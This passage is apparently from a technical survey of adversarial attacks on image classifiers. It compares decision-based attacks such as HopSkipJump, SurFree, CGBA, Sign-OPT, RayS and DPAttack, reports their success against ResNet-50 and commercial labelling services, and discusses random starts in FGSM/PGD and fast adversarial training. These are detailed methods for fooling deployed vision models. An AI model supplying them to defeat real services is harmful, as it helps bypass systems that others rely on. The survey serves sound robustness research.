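At 1,000 queries, searching 2,352 dimensions instead of 84,672 cut the distance to the original image by more than half. By 10,000 queries, the smallest of the five search spaces gave the worst result, because the attack could no longer improve within it. An attacker with few queries should therefore search a smaller space than one with many.

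GeoDA also assumes that the boundary is flat, in which case the shortest path to it from the original image runs along the normal. After each estimate of the normal, GeoDA returns to the original image and searches outwards in that direction, much as the untargeted version of qFool does. It also divides a fixed total number of queries among the rounds in advance, giving each round a constant multiple of the previous round's queries, whereas HopSkipJump's batches grow only with the square root of the round number.

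Reza and colleagues tested GeoDA and HopSkipJump on ResNet-50 with 1,000 images. After 1,000 queries, the median distance from the original image was 8.41 for GeoDA and 13.42 for HopSkipJump. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump had the smaller distance, at 1.79 compared with 2.20 for GeoDA. GeoDA's flat approximation of the boundary is good enough to remove most of the starting noise, but its error matters once the adversarial image is close to the original.

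### SurFree and the search along a circle

While HopSkipJump or GeoDA is estimating the normal to the decision boundary, the adversarial image gets no closer to the original. Maho and colleagues plot this distance against the number of queries and find long plateaus. They also argue that spending fewer queries on each estimate changes little overall, because each round then reduces the distance less but uses fewer queries. SurFree spends no queries on estimating the normal.

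SurFree starts like the others, with a noisy image and a boundary search. It then picks a random direction perpendicular to the line segment from the original image to the boundary point. The segment and the direction define a plane, and SurFree tests only points on the circle in that plane whose diameter is this segment.

If the boundary is flat, the circle is the best place to search. Lines from the two ends of a diameter to any other point on the circle meet at a right angle, so the point where the circle crosses the boundary is the closest boundary point to the original image in the slice. In the two-pixel example, the diameter runs from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.4), and the circle crosses the boundary at (0.544, 0.592), the closest image classified as a dog. A single crossing separates the adversarial part of the arc from the rest, so the attack can find it by repeatedly halving the range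 of angles.

One round has these steps:

1. Draw a random low-frequency pattern. Give it more strength at frequencies where the original image is strong, which hides the change better, and make it perpendicular to the current line and to as many as 100 earlier directions.
2. Test up to six points on the circle, at three angles on each side, starting with the widest.
3. If one of them is adversarial, refine the angle by halving and move to the new boundary point. Then allow wider angles in the next round.
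4. If none is adversarial, give up the direction and use smaller angles next time.

An optional step measures a third boundary point halfway along the arc and fits a curve through all three points, to allow for a slightly curved boundary. Maho and colleagues took this step and the noise shaping from the last watermarking attack in the series.

SurFree starts fast and finishes slowly because the boundary leans less within a random slice as the distance shrinks. At the typical starting distance on ResNet-50, a flat boundary leans by about 35 degrees within a typical random slice, and one successful round removes about 18% of the distance. At a distance of 5, the lean is about 4 degrees and a successful round removes about 0.25%. If the attack tries $k$ random directions on a flat boundary, the distance falls to about $r\sqrt{d/(k+1)}$, where $r$ is the smallest possible distance. With the earlier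 estimate of 48 for $r\sqrt{d}$, a hundred directions would bring it to about 4.8. Reza and colleagues measured a median distance of 8.44 after 1,000 queries and 0.97 after 20,000.

#### Triangles and tangents

*Triangle Attack* (2021) also avoids estimating a normal, and it doesn't need to stay on the boundary. It draws a random line through the original image and works in the plane containing that line and the current adversarial image. In that plane, it builds a triangle from the two images and a third corner, with angles chosen so that the new corner is closer to the original than the current image is. If the new corner is adversarial, the attack moves there, and it adjusts the angles as it goes.

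HopSkipJump moves straight along the estimated normal to the boundary, then searches back towards the original image. The Tangent Attack instead moves to the point where a line from the original just touches an imaginary half-sphere around the boundary point, on the adversarial side. If the boundary is flat, searching back from there ends closer to the original. The improvement was small when Reza and colleagues tested both attacks on ResNet-50. After 20,000 queries in untargeted attacks, the median distance from the original was 1.70 for the Tangent Attack and 1.79 for HopSkipJump.

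### When the boundary bends

Searching outwards from the original along the normal works perfectly if the boundary is flat and the estimate exact. A bent boundary can defeat it even with an exact estimate. Reza and colleagues analyse a slice in which the original is at (0, 0) and the boundary is the parabola

$$y = \frac{x^2}{4p} + h,$$

with the adversarial region above it. The closest adversarial point is at a distance of $h$, and a smaller $p$ means a sharper bend. Suppose the current boundary point lies at a sideways offset $a$. From their equations, the line from the original along the normal misses the adversarial region completely when

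$$|a| > 2\sqrt{\frac{p^3}{h}}.$$

When $h = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, the limit is about 0.71. If the current boundary point is (1, 1.5), the normal there points along (−1, 1), and a line from the original in that direction never meets the parabola. The arc of the circle still crosses the boundary, because one end is adversarial and the other is the original. It crosses at about (−0.35, 1.06), which cuts the distance from 1.80 to 1.12. HopSkipJump avoids the failure by stepping from the boundary point into the adversarial region, halving the step until the result is adversarial.

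CGBA combines SurFree's circle with an estimated normal. The normal chooses the slice, and the search then runs along the semicircle on the side the normal points to:

1. Estimate the normal from $30\sqrt{t}$ queries in a low-frequency space.
2. Test points on the semicircle at 45 degrees from the current line, then 67.5, 78.75 and so on, until one is no longer adversarial.
3. Halve the arc between that point and the current one to find the boundary.

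No point on the circle is further from the original than the old point is, so the new point can't be either. CGBA can therefore work with a rough estimate of the normal.

In targeted attacks, the adversarial region is usually narrow and sharply bent, so a search along the semicircle may leave it early and end at a poor point. The variant CGBA-H starts with half the angle between the current line and the normal, and keeps halving it until it finds an adversarial point on the semicircle. It then searches for the boundary along the straight line from that point to the original image.

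### One comparison under the same conditions

The same attack can give different results in different tests. On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median distance after 1,000 queries in untargeted attacks was 9.75 in Chen and colleagues' test and 13.42 in Reza and colleagues' test, which used different images. The table therefore uses only Reza and colleagues' test, which had 1,000 images for untargeted attacks and 1,000 pairs of images for targeted ones. All attacks had the same random starts.

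| Attack | Untargeted: 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | Targeted: 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 | 64.27 | 34.58 | 7.99 |
| Tangent | 13.98 | 3.77 | 1.70 | 63.09 | 31.94 | 7.87 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 | – | – | – |
| Triangle | 6.26 | 5.39 | 4.73 | – | – | – |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 | – | – | – |
| AHA | – | – | – | 56.55 | 23.04 | 8.23 |
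| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 78.99 | 41.71 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H | 5.78 | 1.51 | 0.62 | 56.01 | 21.83 | 4.03 |

The ranking of the attacks depends on the query budget. In untargeted attacks, the Triangle Attack was nearly the best at 1,000 queries and by far the worst at 20,000, because it hardly improved in between. In targeted attacks, CGBA was last at 1,000 queries but ahead of every attack except CGBA-H at 20,000. Reza and colleagues' explanation is that the boundary looks sharply bent from the original image when the adversarial image is far away, and flatter once it is close.

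They also take the results as evidence against SurFree's argument that estimating a normal wastes queries. The arithmetic for a flat boundary supports this. Spending a thousand queries on a single estimate would give a direction that meets the boundary at a distance of about 1.9. With the same thousand queries, SurFree would reach a distance of about 4.8 if each random direction took ten queries.

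But the table overstates the semicircle's contribution. On ImageNet, CGBA, GeoDA, SurFree and AHA searched smaller spaces, which HopSkipJump and Tangent do not do. The test of dimensions above suggests that the smaller space could account for about half of CGBA's distance at 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, where Reza and colleagues let every attack search all 3,072 values, CGBA's lead was much smaller. Against a ResNet-18 network, the median distances for untargeted attacks after 1,000 queries were 0.41 for CGBA, 0.43 for SurFree and 0.53 for HopSkipJump. After 20,000 queries, they were 0.135, 0.140 and 0.140.

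### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

In *TtBA*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) adjust the direction of the line instead of moving along an arc. Their attack adds the estimated normal, multiplied by a weight $k$, to the current direction. As $k$ grows from zero, the boundary gets closer and then further away. A binary search finds the "bridge" weight, at which the boundary is again as far away as it was at $k = 0$. They observed that two thirds of this weight gives a nearly optimal direction, hence the name Two-third Bridge Attack.

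The two-thirds rule is empirical. On a flat boundary the best weight would be at most half the bridge weight, so the rule presumably reflects how real boundaries curve. TtBA also detects when it is stuck in a local minimum and tries to escape. Chen and colleagues had suspected that targeted HopSkipJump had this problem. Wang and colleagues report better results than earlier attacks on most of the models and data sets they tested, which included ImageNet.

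*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) presents TEA, a targeted attack that uses information in the images before relying on the boundary's geometry. TEA starts from an image of the target class and uses the edges in that image to decide how to change it towards the original while keeping the target label. With small query budgets, it used nearly 70% fewer queries than the best earlier attacks.

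Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, run CGBA's search inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. Their attack changes this list, rebuilds an image from both the old and new lists, and adds only the difference between the two rebuilt images to the original. This preserves the fine detail that the autoencoder would otherwise blur. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, they report changes six times smaller than those of the best earlier methods.

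They also claim that adding differences doubles the number of available dimensions from $k$ to $2k$. Their theorem proves only that the differences have at most $2k$ dimensions. In the attack, one of the two rebuilt images stays fixed, so the search for any one original still has at most $k$ dimensions. The better results more likely come from keeping the original's detail and searching patterns that the autoencoder has learned from real photographs.

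## Searching for the best direction from the original image

Ray-search attacks look for the direction $\theta$ with the shortest boundary distance $f(\theta)$. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach with an attack called Opt.

Every ray begins at the original image, but the search cannot start from a zero perturbation, which has no direction and so no value of $f$. The attacker must first choose an initial direction.

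### Turning labels into distances

If the boundary is flat and lies at a distance $r$ from the original, a ray at an angle $\alpha$ to the shortest path has

$$f(\theta) = \frac{r}{\cos \alpha}.$$

In the two-pixel example, where $r$ is 0.24, a ray 30 degrees off the best direction meets the boundary at a distance of 0.28, and one 60 degrees off meets it at 0.48. At 90 degrees or more, the ray never meets the boundary and $f$ is infinite. The length of $\theta$ does not affect $f$.

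Cheng and colleagues argue that $f$ is usually continuous, but it can jump because real boundaries are not flat. If a ray barely clips a bump in the adversarial region, a slight turn makes it miss the bump and meet the boundary further out.

To measure the distance to the boundary in the first direction, Opt moves outward from the original image in equal steps until the label changes, then runs a binary search between the last two points. A binary search over the whole line would take fewer queries, but it could find a later crossing instead of the first one. Each new direction is close to an old one, so Opt starts at the old distance and moves in or out by 1% at a time until the boundary lies between two points.

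The attack then estimates how $f$ changes as the direction changes. It adds a small random vector $u$ to the direction, measures the new distance, and computes

$$\hat{g} = \frac{f(\theta + \beta u) - f(\theta)}{\beta}\, u$$

with $\beta$ = 0.005. It averages 20 such estimates, turns the ray the opposite way, and tries several step sizes to find one that works.

Opt can start with the direction toward an image of another class, which guarantees a finite distance to the boundary. If the first ray missed the adversarial region, nearby rays would probably miss it too, and the estimates would not help improve the direction.

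Unlike the Boundary Attack, Opt has a convergence guarantee. If the slope of $f$ changes smoothly and the distance measurements are precise enough, the number of steps needed to bring the average slope down to $\delta$ grows no faster than $d/\delta^2$. The guarantee covers only the slope, so the attack may settle in a poor local minimum. The guarantee is also weak for large images, where $d$ is 150,528.

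The gains were uneven. On ResNet-50, Opt reached an average distance of 4.7 after about 127,000 queries, and the Boundary Attack reached 6.0 after about 123,000. On MNIST, Opt needed roughly a third as many queries for a slightly better result. But in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, Opt was slightly worse after about 141,000 queries (0.237 against 0.221). The paper's summary, that Opt needs a third to a quarter of the queries, fits MNIST much better than the other two data sets.

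Opt also works on models without gradients. Cheng and colleagues used it to attack a handwritten-digit classifier made of decision trees, whose output changes in steps. After about 32,000 queries the average distance was 0.55, roughly half the distance needed to fool the neural network for the same digits.

### One query instead of a boundary search

Opt uses many queries because it runs a search for every random vector, and each search takes tens of queries. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaces the search with a single query. It queries the point in the new direction at the old boundary distance. If this point is adversarial, the boundary is closer in the new direction, and otherwise it is farther away.

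For example, suppose the current direction in the two-pixel image is (1, 0), with a distance of 0.40. The attacker tries the direction (1, 0.1). At a distance of 0.40 the new point is (0.798, 0.440), where $S$ = 0.15, so the classifier returns "dog" and the new direction is better. Sign-OPT uses this one query to establish only that the distance has fallen, whereas Opt would have run a whole search to measure the drop from 0.40 to 0.355.

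The attack tests 200 random vectors per step and adds them up, with a plus or minus sign according to the answer:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \operatorname{sign}\big(f(\theta + \beta u_q) - f(\theta)\big)\, u_q.$$

The gradient estimate loses little accuracy when it uses only the sign of each change and not its size. With $Q$ exact measurements, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient of $f$ is about $\sqrt{Q/d}$. With $Q$ signs, it is about $\sqrt{2Q/(\pi d)}$, or 80% as large. On an ImageNet image, Opt's 20 exact measurements take several hundred queries and give a cosine of about 0.012, while Sign-OPT's 200 queries give about 0.029.

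Sign-OPT's sum is almost the same as the one HopSkipJump uses to estimate the normal to the boundary. But HopSkipJump places its test points all around a boundary point, while Sign-OPT places them at one fixed distance from the original image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 the two attacks used similar numbers of queries. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, and Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller change to the image.

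Cheng and colleagues also compared Sign-OPT with older attacks, using 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 network. They ran Brunner and colleagues' biased Boundary Attack without its surrogate model to keep the comparison fair.

| Attack | Distance after 4,000 queries | 30,000 | 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 209.6 | 17.4 | 4.6 |
| Opt | 83.9 | 16.8 | 4.3 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 16.7 | 13.3 | 12.9 |
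| Sign-OPT | 23.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The table's caption labels these figures as averages, but the text describes medians. A median fits better because exactly half of Sign-OPT's images were within a distance of 3.0 after 30,000 queries. The figures are comparable only with one another, because this test and the Boundary Attack paper probably measured distance on different scales. The Carlini & Wagner attack, which uses gradients, needed a distance of 1.5 in this test and about 0.18 in that paper.

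Sign-OPT also has a convergence theorem, but it guarantees little for large images. The bound on the remaining slope has one term that shrinks with more steps and another, proportional to $d/\sqrt{Q}$, that doesn't. With $Q = 200$ queries per step on an ImageNet image, the second term is about 10,600 times an unknown constant. The experiments were more encouraging, because changing $Q$ affected the speed of the attack but not the final distance.

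Sign-OPT measures 100 random directions and starts from the best. Targeted attacks use 100 pictures of the target class instead. If ResNet-50 had a single flat boundary, the best of 100 random rays would be about 19 long, compared with about 48 for a typical ray. But measured distances vary much less than they would with a flat boundary, so the real gain is probably smaller. Choosing this way also takes at least 100 queries, which may be all an attacker has.

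### Surrogate hints and momentum

A surrogate model can make each step of the search more accurate. Prior-OPT takes some of its test directions from the gradients of surrogate models instead of drawing them all at random. A surrogate direction that has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient is as accurate as an estimate from about 2,400 random sign queries. If the surrogate is poor, the target's labels show that its direction doesn't shorten the distance, and the attack relies on the random directions instead.

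ARS-OPT, by Xu and colleagues, speeds up the search without a surrogate by adding momentum, so each step carries over part of the earlier ones. It borrows from Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, estimating the gradient at the direction the momentum is heading towards rather than at the current one. PARS-OPT adds hints from a surrogate.

Xu and colleagues offer a convergence analysis to explain the speed-up. For smooth convex (bowl-shaped) functions, Nesterov's method cuts the error after $T$ steps from the order of $1/T$ to $1/T^2$. The boundary distance is not convex in $\theta$, even when the boundary is flat, so an attacker can't count on that rate. The experiments provide stronger evidence. The two attacks were more query-efficient than 13 earlier ones on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a CLIP-based model, although PARS-OPT's lead over Prior-OPT on CLIP was small.

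### Directions made only of signs

Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, only the largest change to any pixel value counts, so an attacker may as well use sign directions, whose entries are all +1 or −1, as GuidedRay does. *RayS* (Chen, 2020) uses this to replace the continuous search with a search over sign directions.

Random guessing would take far more queries than any realistic budget allows. *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how many random sign lists are enough for an even chance that one has a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient. (This is the current version of *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, which earlier sections cited.) For a CIFAR-10 image, the formula gives 15 trillion, although the paper prints the number as $1.5^{13}$, which is less than 200. The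 formula greatly overestimates the number needed, and a direct calculation with the normal distribution gives about 46 million.

RayS avoids this by flipping whole blocks of signs, because neighbouring values often need to move the same way:

1. Start with every sign positive, and find the boundary distance. This amounts to brightening the whole picture evenly.
2. Divide the list of values into two blocks.
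3. Flip the signs in one block, and send one query at the best distance so far.
4. If the result is adversarial, the new direction is shorter. Keep it and run a boundary search for its exact distance. If not, undo the flip.
5. When every block has had its turn, divide the list into twice as many blocks and repeat.

An image with four values shows how this works. Suppose the classifier returns "dog" when

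$$S = 4x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3 - 2x_4 - 4.2$$

is positive, and the original has all four values at 0.5, which gives $S$ = −1.2, a cat. The best direction raises the first three values and lowers the fourth. The attacker doesn't know that and sees only the "Answer" column.

| Signs | Distance tested | $S$ | Answer | Best distance so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | boundary search | – | – | 0.20 |
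| − − + + | 0.20 | −2.8 | cat | 0.20 |
| + + − − | 0.20 | 0.4 | dog | 0.15 |
| − + − − | 0.15 | −1.2 | cat | 0.15 |
| + − − − | 0.15 | −0.9 | cat | 0.15 |
| + + + − | 0.15 | 0.3 | dog | 0.12 |
| + + + + | 0.12 | −0.48 | cat | 0.12 |

The search finds the best signs with six single queries and three boundary searches. The third row also shows a weakness of working in blocks. Flipping the last two values together helps with one and hurts with the other, so the distance falls only to 0.15. Liu and colleagues call this gain cancellation.

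RayS needs no gradient estimate, and Chen found that it could expose models that only appear robust. On several defences, the model's accuracy was lower under RayS than under PGD, the most popular gradient-based attack, by as much as 28 percentage points. Such a gap is a sign of gradient masking.

ADBA, a 2025 attack, saves most of the remaining boundary searches. It also starts from the all-ones direction, but it flips two neighbouring blocks separately and tests both results at the same distance. If only one is adversarial, ADBA keeps it without measuring its exact distance. If both are, it reduces the distance until only one still is, and keeps that one. If neither is, it leaves the direction unchanged.

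In the four-value example, suppose ADBA is working at a distance of 0.25. In the first pair, only + + − − is adversarial, so ADBA selects it after two queries. In the next pair, neither candidate is adversarial. In the last pair, + + + − and + + + + are both adversarial at 0.25, but only + + + − is adversarial at 0.15, so ADBA selects it. After eight queries, ADBA has found the best signs and an upper bound of 0.15 on the distance, which is exactly 0.12.

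### A starting direction computed from the image

The all-ones vector is simple but doesn't depend on the image or on what neural networks are sensitive to. DPAttack, which Liu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, computes its first direction from the image without sending any queries.

DPAttack uses the block discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform divides a picture into small squares and describes each one as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth to finely detailed. DPAttack measures how much the strength of each pattern varies across the picture. It then draws random noise in which the patterns vary by the same amounts, turns this noise back into pixels, and keeps only the sign of each pixel value. The result has patches of the same sign instead of the fine grain of ordinary noise.

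Liu and colleagues measured the boundary distance on ResNet-50 along this direction and seven others, and the table gives the averages. An $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.1 is about 25 steps on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

| Starting direction | $\ell_2$ distance | $\ell_\infty$ distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 49.4 | 0.363 |
| Uniform noise | 49.7 | 0.315 |
| Picture of another class | 55.2 | 0.362 |
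| All ones, in RayS | 147.8 | 0.518 |
| All ones, in ADBA | 114.9 | 0.354 |
| Blocks of alternating sign | 39.3 | 0.108 |
| Random coloured squares | 35.1 | 0.091 |
| Frequency-based | 28.9 | 0.078 |

The frequency-based direction gave the shortest distance to the boundary on both measures. Its $\ell_2$ distance was about 59% of that for Gaussian noise. This is a worthwhile gain, but the distance is still hundreds of times larger than that of the best perturbation known for this network.

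The $\ell_\infty$ column exaggerates the gain. Gaussian noise changes a few values by a lot and most by much less, while a sign direction changes every value by the same amount. If an attacker kept only the signs of the noise, a distance of 49.4 would correspond to a change of about 0.13 per value. The noise start would then be about 1.6 times as far from the original image as the frequency-based start, rather than 4.7 times.

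The all-ones direction has by far the longest $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary. RayS has to brighten the image by an average of 132 out of 255 brightness levels before the label changes, which would leave most photographs nearly white. RayS and ADBA both start from all ones, so their distances should agree, but they differ, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why.

#### Why the frequency-based direction might work

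The paper's explanation is that, under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the signs of the loss gradient give the best direction for a small step. Liu and colleagues define a start's alignment as the share of its signs that match the gradient's minus the share that don't. As noted earlier, random noise has an expected alignment of zero, and this holds whenever the noise is symmetric around zero and independent of the gradient. The all-ones vector also has an alignment of about zero if the gradient has about as many positive as negative values, which their measurements on 1,000 images support.

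For the frequency-based start they derive a positive expected alignment,

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho_i),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the correlation, at colour value $i$, between the noise and a random stand-in for the gradient. A correlation of 0.1 everywhere would give an alignment of 0.064, or about 53% of the signs right. The proof assumes that the noise and the stand-in follow a joint normal distribution, that they are positively correlated on average across the wave patterns, and that the stand-in's signs tend to agree with those of the true gradient.

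Assuming a positive correlation comes close to assuming the result. DPAttack draws its noise around zero without querying the model, so any draw is as likely as its exact opposite. For a given image and model, the expected alignment is therefore zero, as it is for ordinary noise. Matching the frequencies can make the alignment larger in magnitude, but it may be positive or negative. A larger alignment of either sign could still shorten the distance to the boundary, because a ray that points away from one wrong label often reaches another.

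The link between image statistics and model sensitivity is also weaker than the paper suggests. Liu and colleagues tested whether models are most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in ordinary photographs. On a vision transformer, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was between 0.81 and 0.93 for brightness and the two colour channels. On ResNet-50 it was above 0.9 for the colour channels but only 0.03 for brightness, the channel models are most sensitive to. The frequency-based start still did well on ResNet-50, so the theory does not fully explain its success.

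An attacker who knew the model could do better by putting all the noise into the single direction to which that model is most sensitive. For ResNet-50, this raised success by 8.5 percentage points at 50 queries and 5 points at 500. The same direction lowered success on a vision transformer by 21 points, so the image's own frequencies are a safer choice when the attacker doesn't know which model the service uses.

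### How much the start adds to a complete attack

DPAttack's search treats each run of equal signs in the starting direction as one unit, so a flip never splits a run. With squares of 8 by 8 pixels, an ImageNet image has about 11,000 units instead of 150,528 values. The search also keeps good candidates that ADBA would discard.

The main test used 200 ImageNet images, ResNet-50 and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05. HopSkipJump was one of the attacks that start from noise. The DPAttack version shown here uses a few queries to choose the size of its squares.

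| Attack | Success within 50 queries | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 70.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 87.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 92.0% | 100% |

DPAttack's lead is largest at 50 queries and has disappeared by 5,000. Much of the early lead comes from its starting point. Another version of DPAttack, using the square size that worked best for each model, succeeded on 37% of the images within 10 queries, before the search could do much. But a short starting distance can't be the only thing that helps, because RayS starts three times as far away as noise in $\ell_2$ distance and still did far better than HopSkipJump.

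The pattern was similar on commercial image-labelling services. With the same limit, ADBA succeeded on 53% of images on Google's service, and the two versions of DPAttack succeeded on 91% and 100%. On Tencent's service, ADBA succeeded on 33% and DPAttack on 67% and 75%. DPAttack's advantage was much smaller on an ImageNet network trained to resist attacks. After 1,000 queries, ADBA had succeeded on 45.0% of images and DPAttack on 48.5% and 50.5%.

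DPAttack also led in most tests under an $\ell_2$ limit, but those results deserve more caution. With a limit of 5 on ResNet-50, CGBA succeeded on only 34% of the images after 5,000 queries. Reza and colleagues had measured a median distance of 1.44 for CGBA at that budget, so more than half of their images were well inside the limit. The two tests used different images, but the gap is so large that CGBA's settings were probably worse in the newer test.

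The test used above to compare noise with pictures also gives the clearest evidence about starting directions. It combined each start with both ADBA's search and DPAttack's. The table shows success rates on the network trained to resist attacks.

| Starting direction | With ADBA's search | With DPAttack's search |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 16.5% | 42.0% |
| Uniform noise | 18.0% | 43.5% |
| Picture of another class | 36.5% | 43.0% |
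| All ones | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Blocks of alternating sign | 27.5% | 44.0% |
| Random coloured squares | 35.0% | 48.0% |
| Frequency-based | 28.5% | 47.0% |
| Better of frequency-based and coloured squares | 37.0% | 50.5% |

With ADBA's search, the all-ones vector beat every other starting direction, including those designed to be better, even though the boundary is far away in the all-ones direction. Every block of the all-ones vector has a single sign, so flipping a block can correct a whole region at once. A block of noise contains as many signs that should flip as signs that shouldn't, so flipping it gains almost nothing.

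With DPAttack's search, the starts scored much closer together, from 42.0% to 50.5%. The full design beat all ones by 5.5 points, but that gap could be partly luck, because with 200 images each rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. All ones scored 45.0% with both searches because it has no pattern of runs for DPAttack to follow.

The start mattered more on an ordinary vision transformer. With 500 queries and DPAttack's search, the success rate was 70.5% when starting from Gaussian noise and 85.5% with the full designed start. But with ADBA's search, the designed start reached 77.0%, barely more than the 75.5% that ADBA achieved when starting from all ones in the main comparison.

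## Zero and random starts when gradients or scores are available

A label-only attack has to move away from the original image because small changes to that image don't change the label. Attacks that use gradients or scores can get useful information from the first query, so they can start from the unmodified image, and several do. Others first add small random noise. Whether the noise helps depends largely on how the model's loss behaves around the image. The loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability, and the attacker tries to raise it.

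### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from 2014, takes a single step from the original image:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $y$ the correct label and $\varepsilon$ the limit on the change to any value. Iterative attacks take several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and, after each one, move any value past the limit back to it. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, gives the usual names. The basic iterative method (BIM) starts at the original input, and projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point in the allowed ball. However, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write PGD with a zero initial perturbation and give the random start as an alternative.

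If the loss is linear, a random start can only slow the attack down. In the two-pixel example with a limit of 0.2, FGSM moves the cat in one step from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.6), where $S$ = 0.2 and the image is classified as a dog. If the attack instead starts at the random point (0.25, 0.5), one step of 0.2, clipped to the limit, takes it to (0.45, 0.6), where $S$ = −0.25 and the image is still classified as a cat. It needs a second step to reach (0.6, 0.6).

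Curved losses are different. Suppose an attacker may change one value by up to 0.1 in either direction, and a change of $\delta$ raises the loss by

$$\delta - 0.03 \sin(50\,\delta).$$

Raising the value by 0.1 increases the loss by 0.13, and lowering it by 0.1 reduces the loss by 0.13. But the slope at zero is −0.5, so FGSM lowers the value. BIM with steps of 0.025 moves down to −0.025, where the slope is positive, then returns to zero and keeps alternating between the two points. PGD reaches the best point if its random start lies above about 0.017, which happens 42% of the time. With five random starts, at least one succeeds 93% of the time.

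### Why noise came before the gradient step

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found misleading slopes of this kind in models that had undergone adversarial training. In adversarial training, the defender attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. If the defender uses a single-step attack, the model can reach a low training loss either by becoming robust or by bending its loss so sharply around each image that a single step goes the wrong way. The models in the paper had bent their loss in this way instead of becoming robust.

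The evidence came from an Inception v3 network trained on a relative of FGSM that steps towards the least likely label. On an ordinary Inception v3, this step reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found. On the adversarially trained one, it reached 7%. (The paper writes "within 19%", but a drop to 7% means a weaker attack only if the figure is a share.) The adversarially trained model's gradients were larger than the ordinary model's, 0.17 against 0.10, so its loss was not flat. Its gradients were also less effective for attacking it than another model's. Perturbations computed on the network itself gave it an error rate of 26.6%, compared with 36.3% for perturbations computed on a separate Inception v4.

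Tramèr and colleagues therefore moved the image a little at random before computing the gradient. Their attack is called R+FGSM, and *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review, writes it as

$$x_{\text{rand}} = x + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(z), \qquad x' = x_{\text{rand}} + (\varepsilon - \alpha) \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L(x_{\text{rand}}, y)\big),$$

where $z$ is a list of normally distributed random numbers. The two steps together stay within $\varepsilon$. In the one-value example, with $\alpha$ = 0.05, a random step up leads to +0.1, the best point, and a random step down leads back to zero. FGSM always ends at the worst point.

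R+FGSM succeeded more often than FGSM on two adversarially trained Inception models. On one of them it also beat two steps of BIM, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. BIM uses a gradient for both steps, so replacing one with a random step should not help unless the gradients are misleading. R+FGSM also outperformed FGSM on ordinary models, which suggests that some of the curvature that makes gradients misleading is present without adversarial training. These 2017 results cover one-step and two-step attacks, and researchers now usually measure robustness with many more steps.

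### The dispute over fast adversarial training

Training against PGD avoids the problem but multiplies the computation, because every training step needs several extra gradients. A well-known PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model took about 80 hours to train. In 2020 Wong and colleagues argued that FGSM would work after all if each step began at a random point in the allowed ball. They trained CIFAR-10 models with a limit of 8/255 and used PGD with 50 steps and 10 random starts to measure robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still labels correctly under attack.

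| Training attack | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, start from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
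| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that a nonzero start was the main reason for success and that the exact starting point mattered little. They called the failure in the zero-start row "catastrophic overfitting." Partway through training on a one-step attack, the model loses nearly all its resistance to attacks with many steps. When they stopped the zero-start run early, the model kept a robust accuracy of 38.86%, but its accuracy on clean images was only 71.14%.

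The row with a step of 16/255 is awkward for that conclusion, because it has a random start and still fails. The allowed range is 16/255 wide, so a step of that length takes every value to one of its two limits wherever it started. FGSM from zero does the same. Two explanations fit this pattern. Perhaps the model needs to see perturbations from all over the ball, or perhaps it needs shorter ones. If a value starts at a random point between −$\varepsilon$ and +$\varepsilon$ and takes a step of $a\varepsilon$, its typical size afterwards is

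$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{a^2}{2} - \tfrac{a^3}{6}}.$$

This is 82% of the limit for a step of 8/255, 89% for 10/255 and 100% for 16/255.

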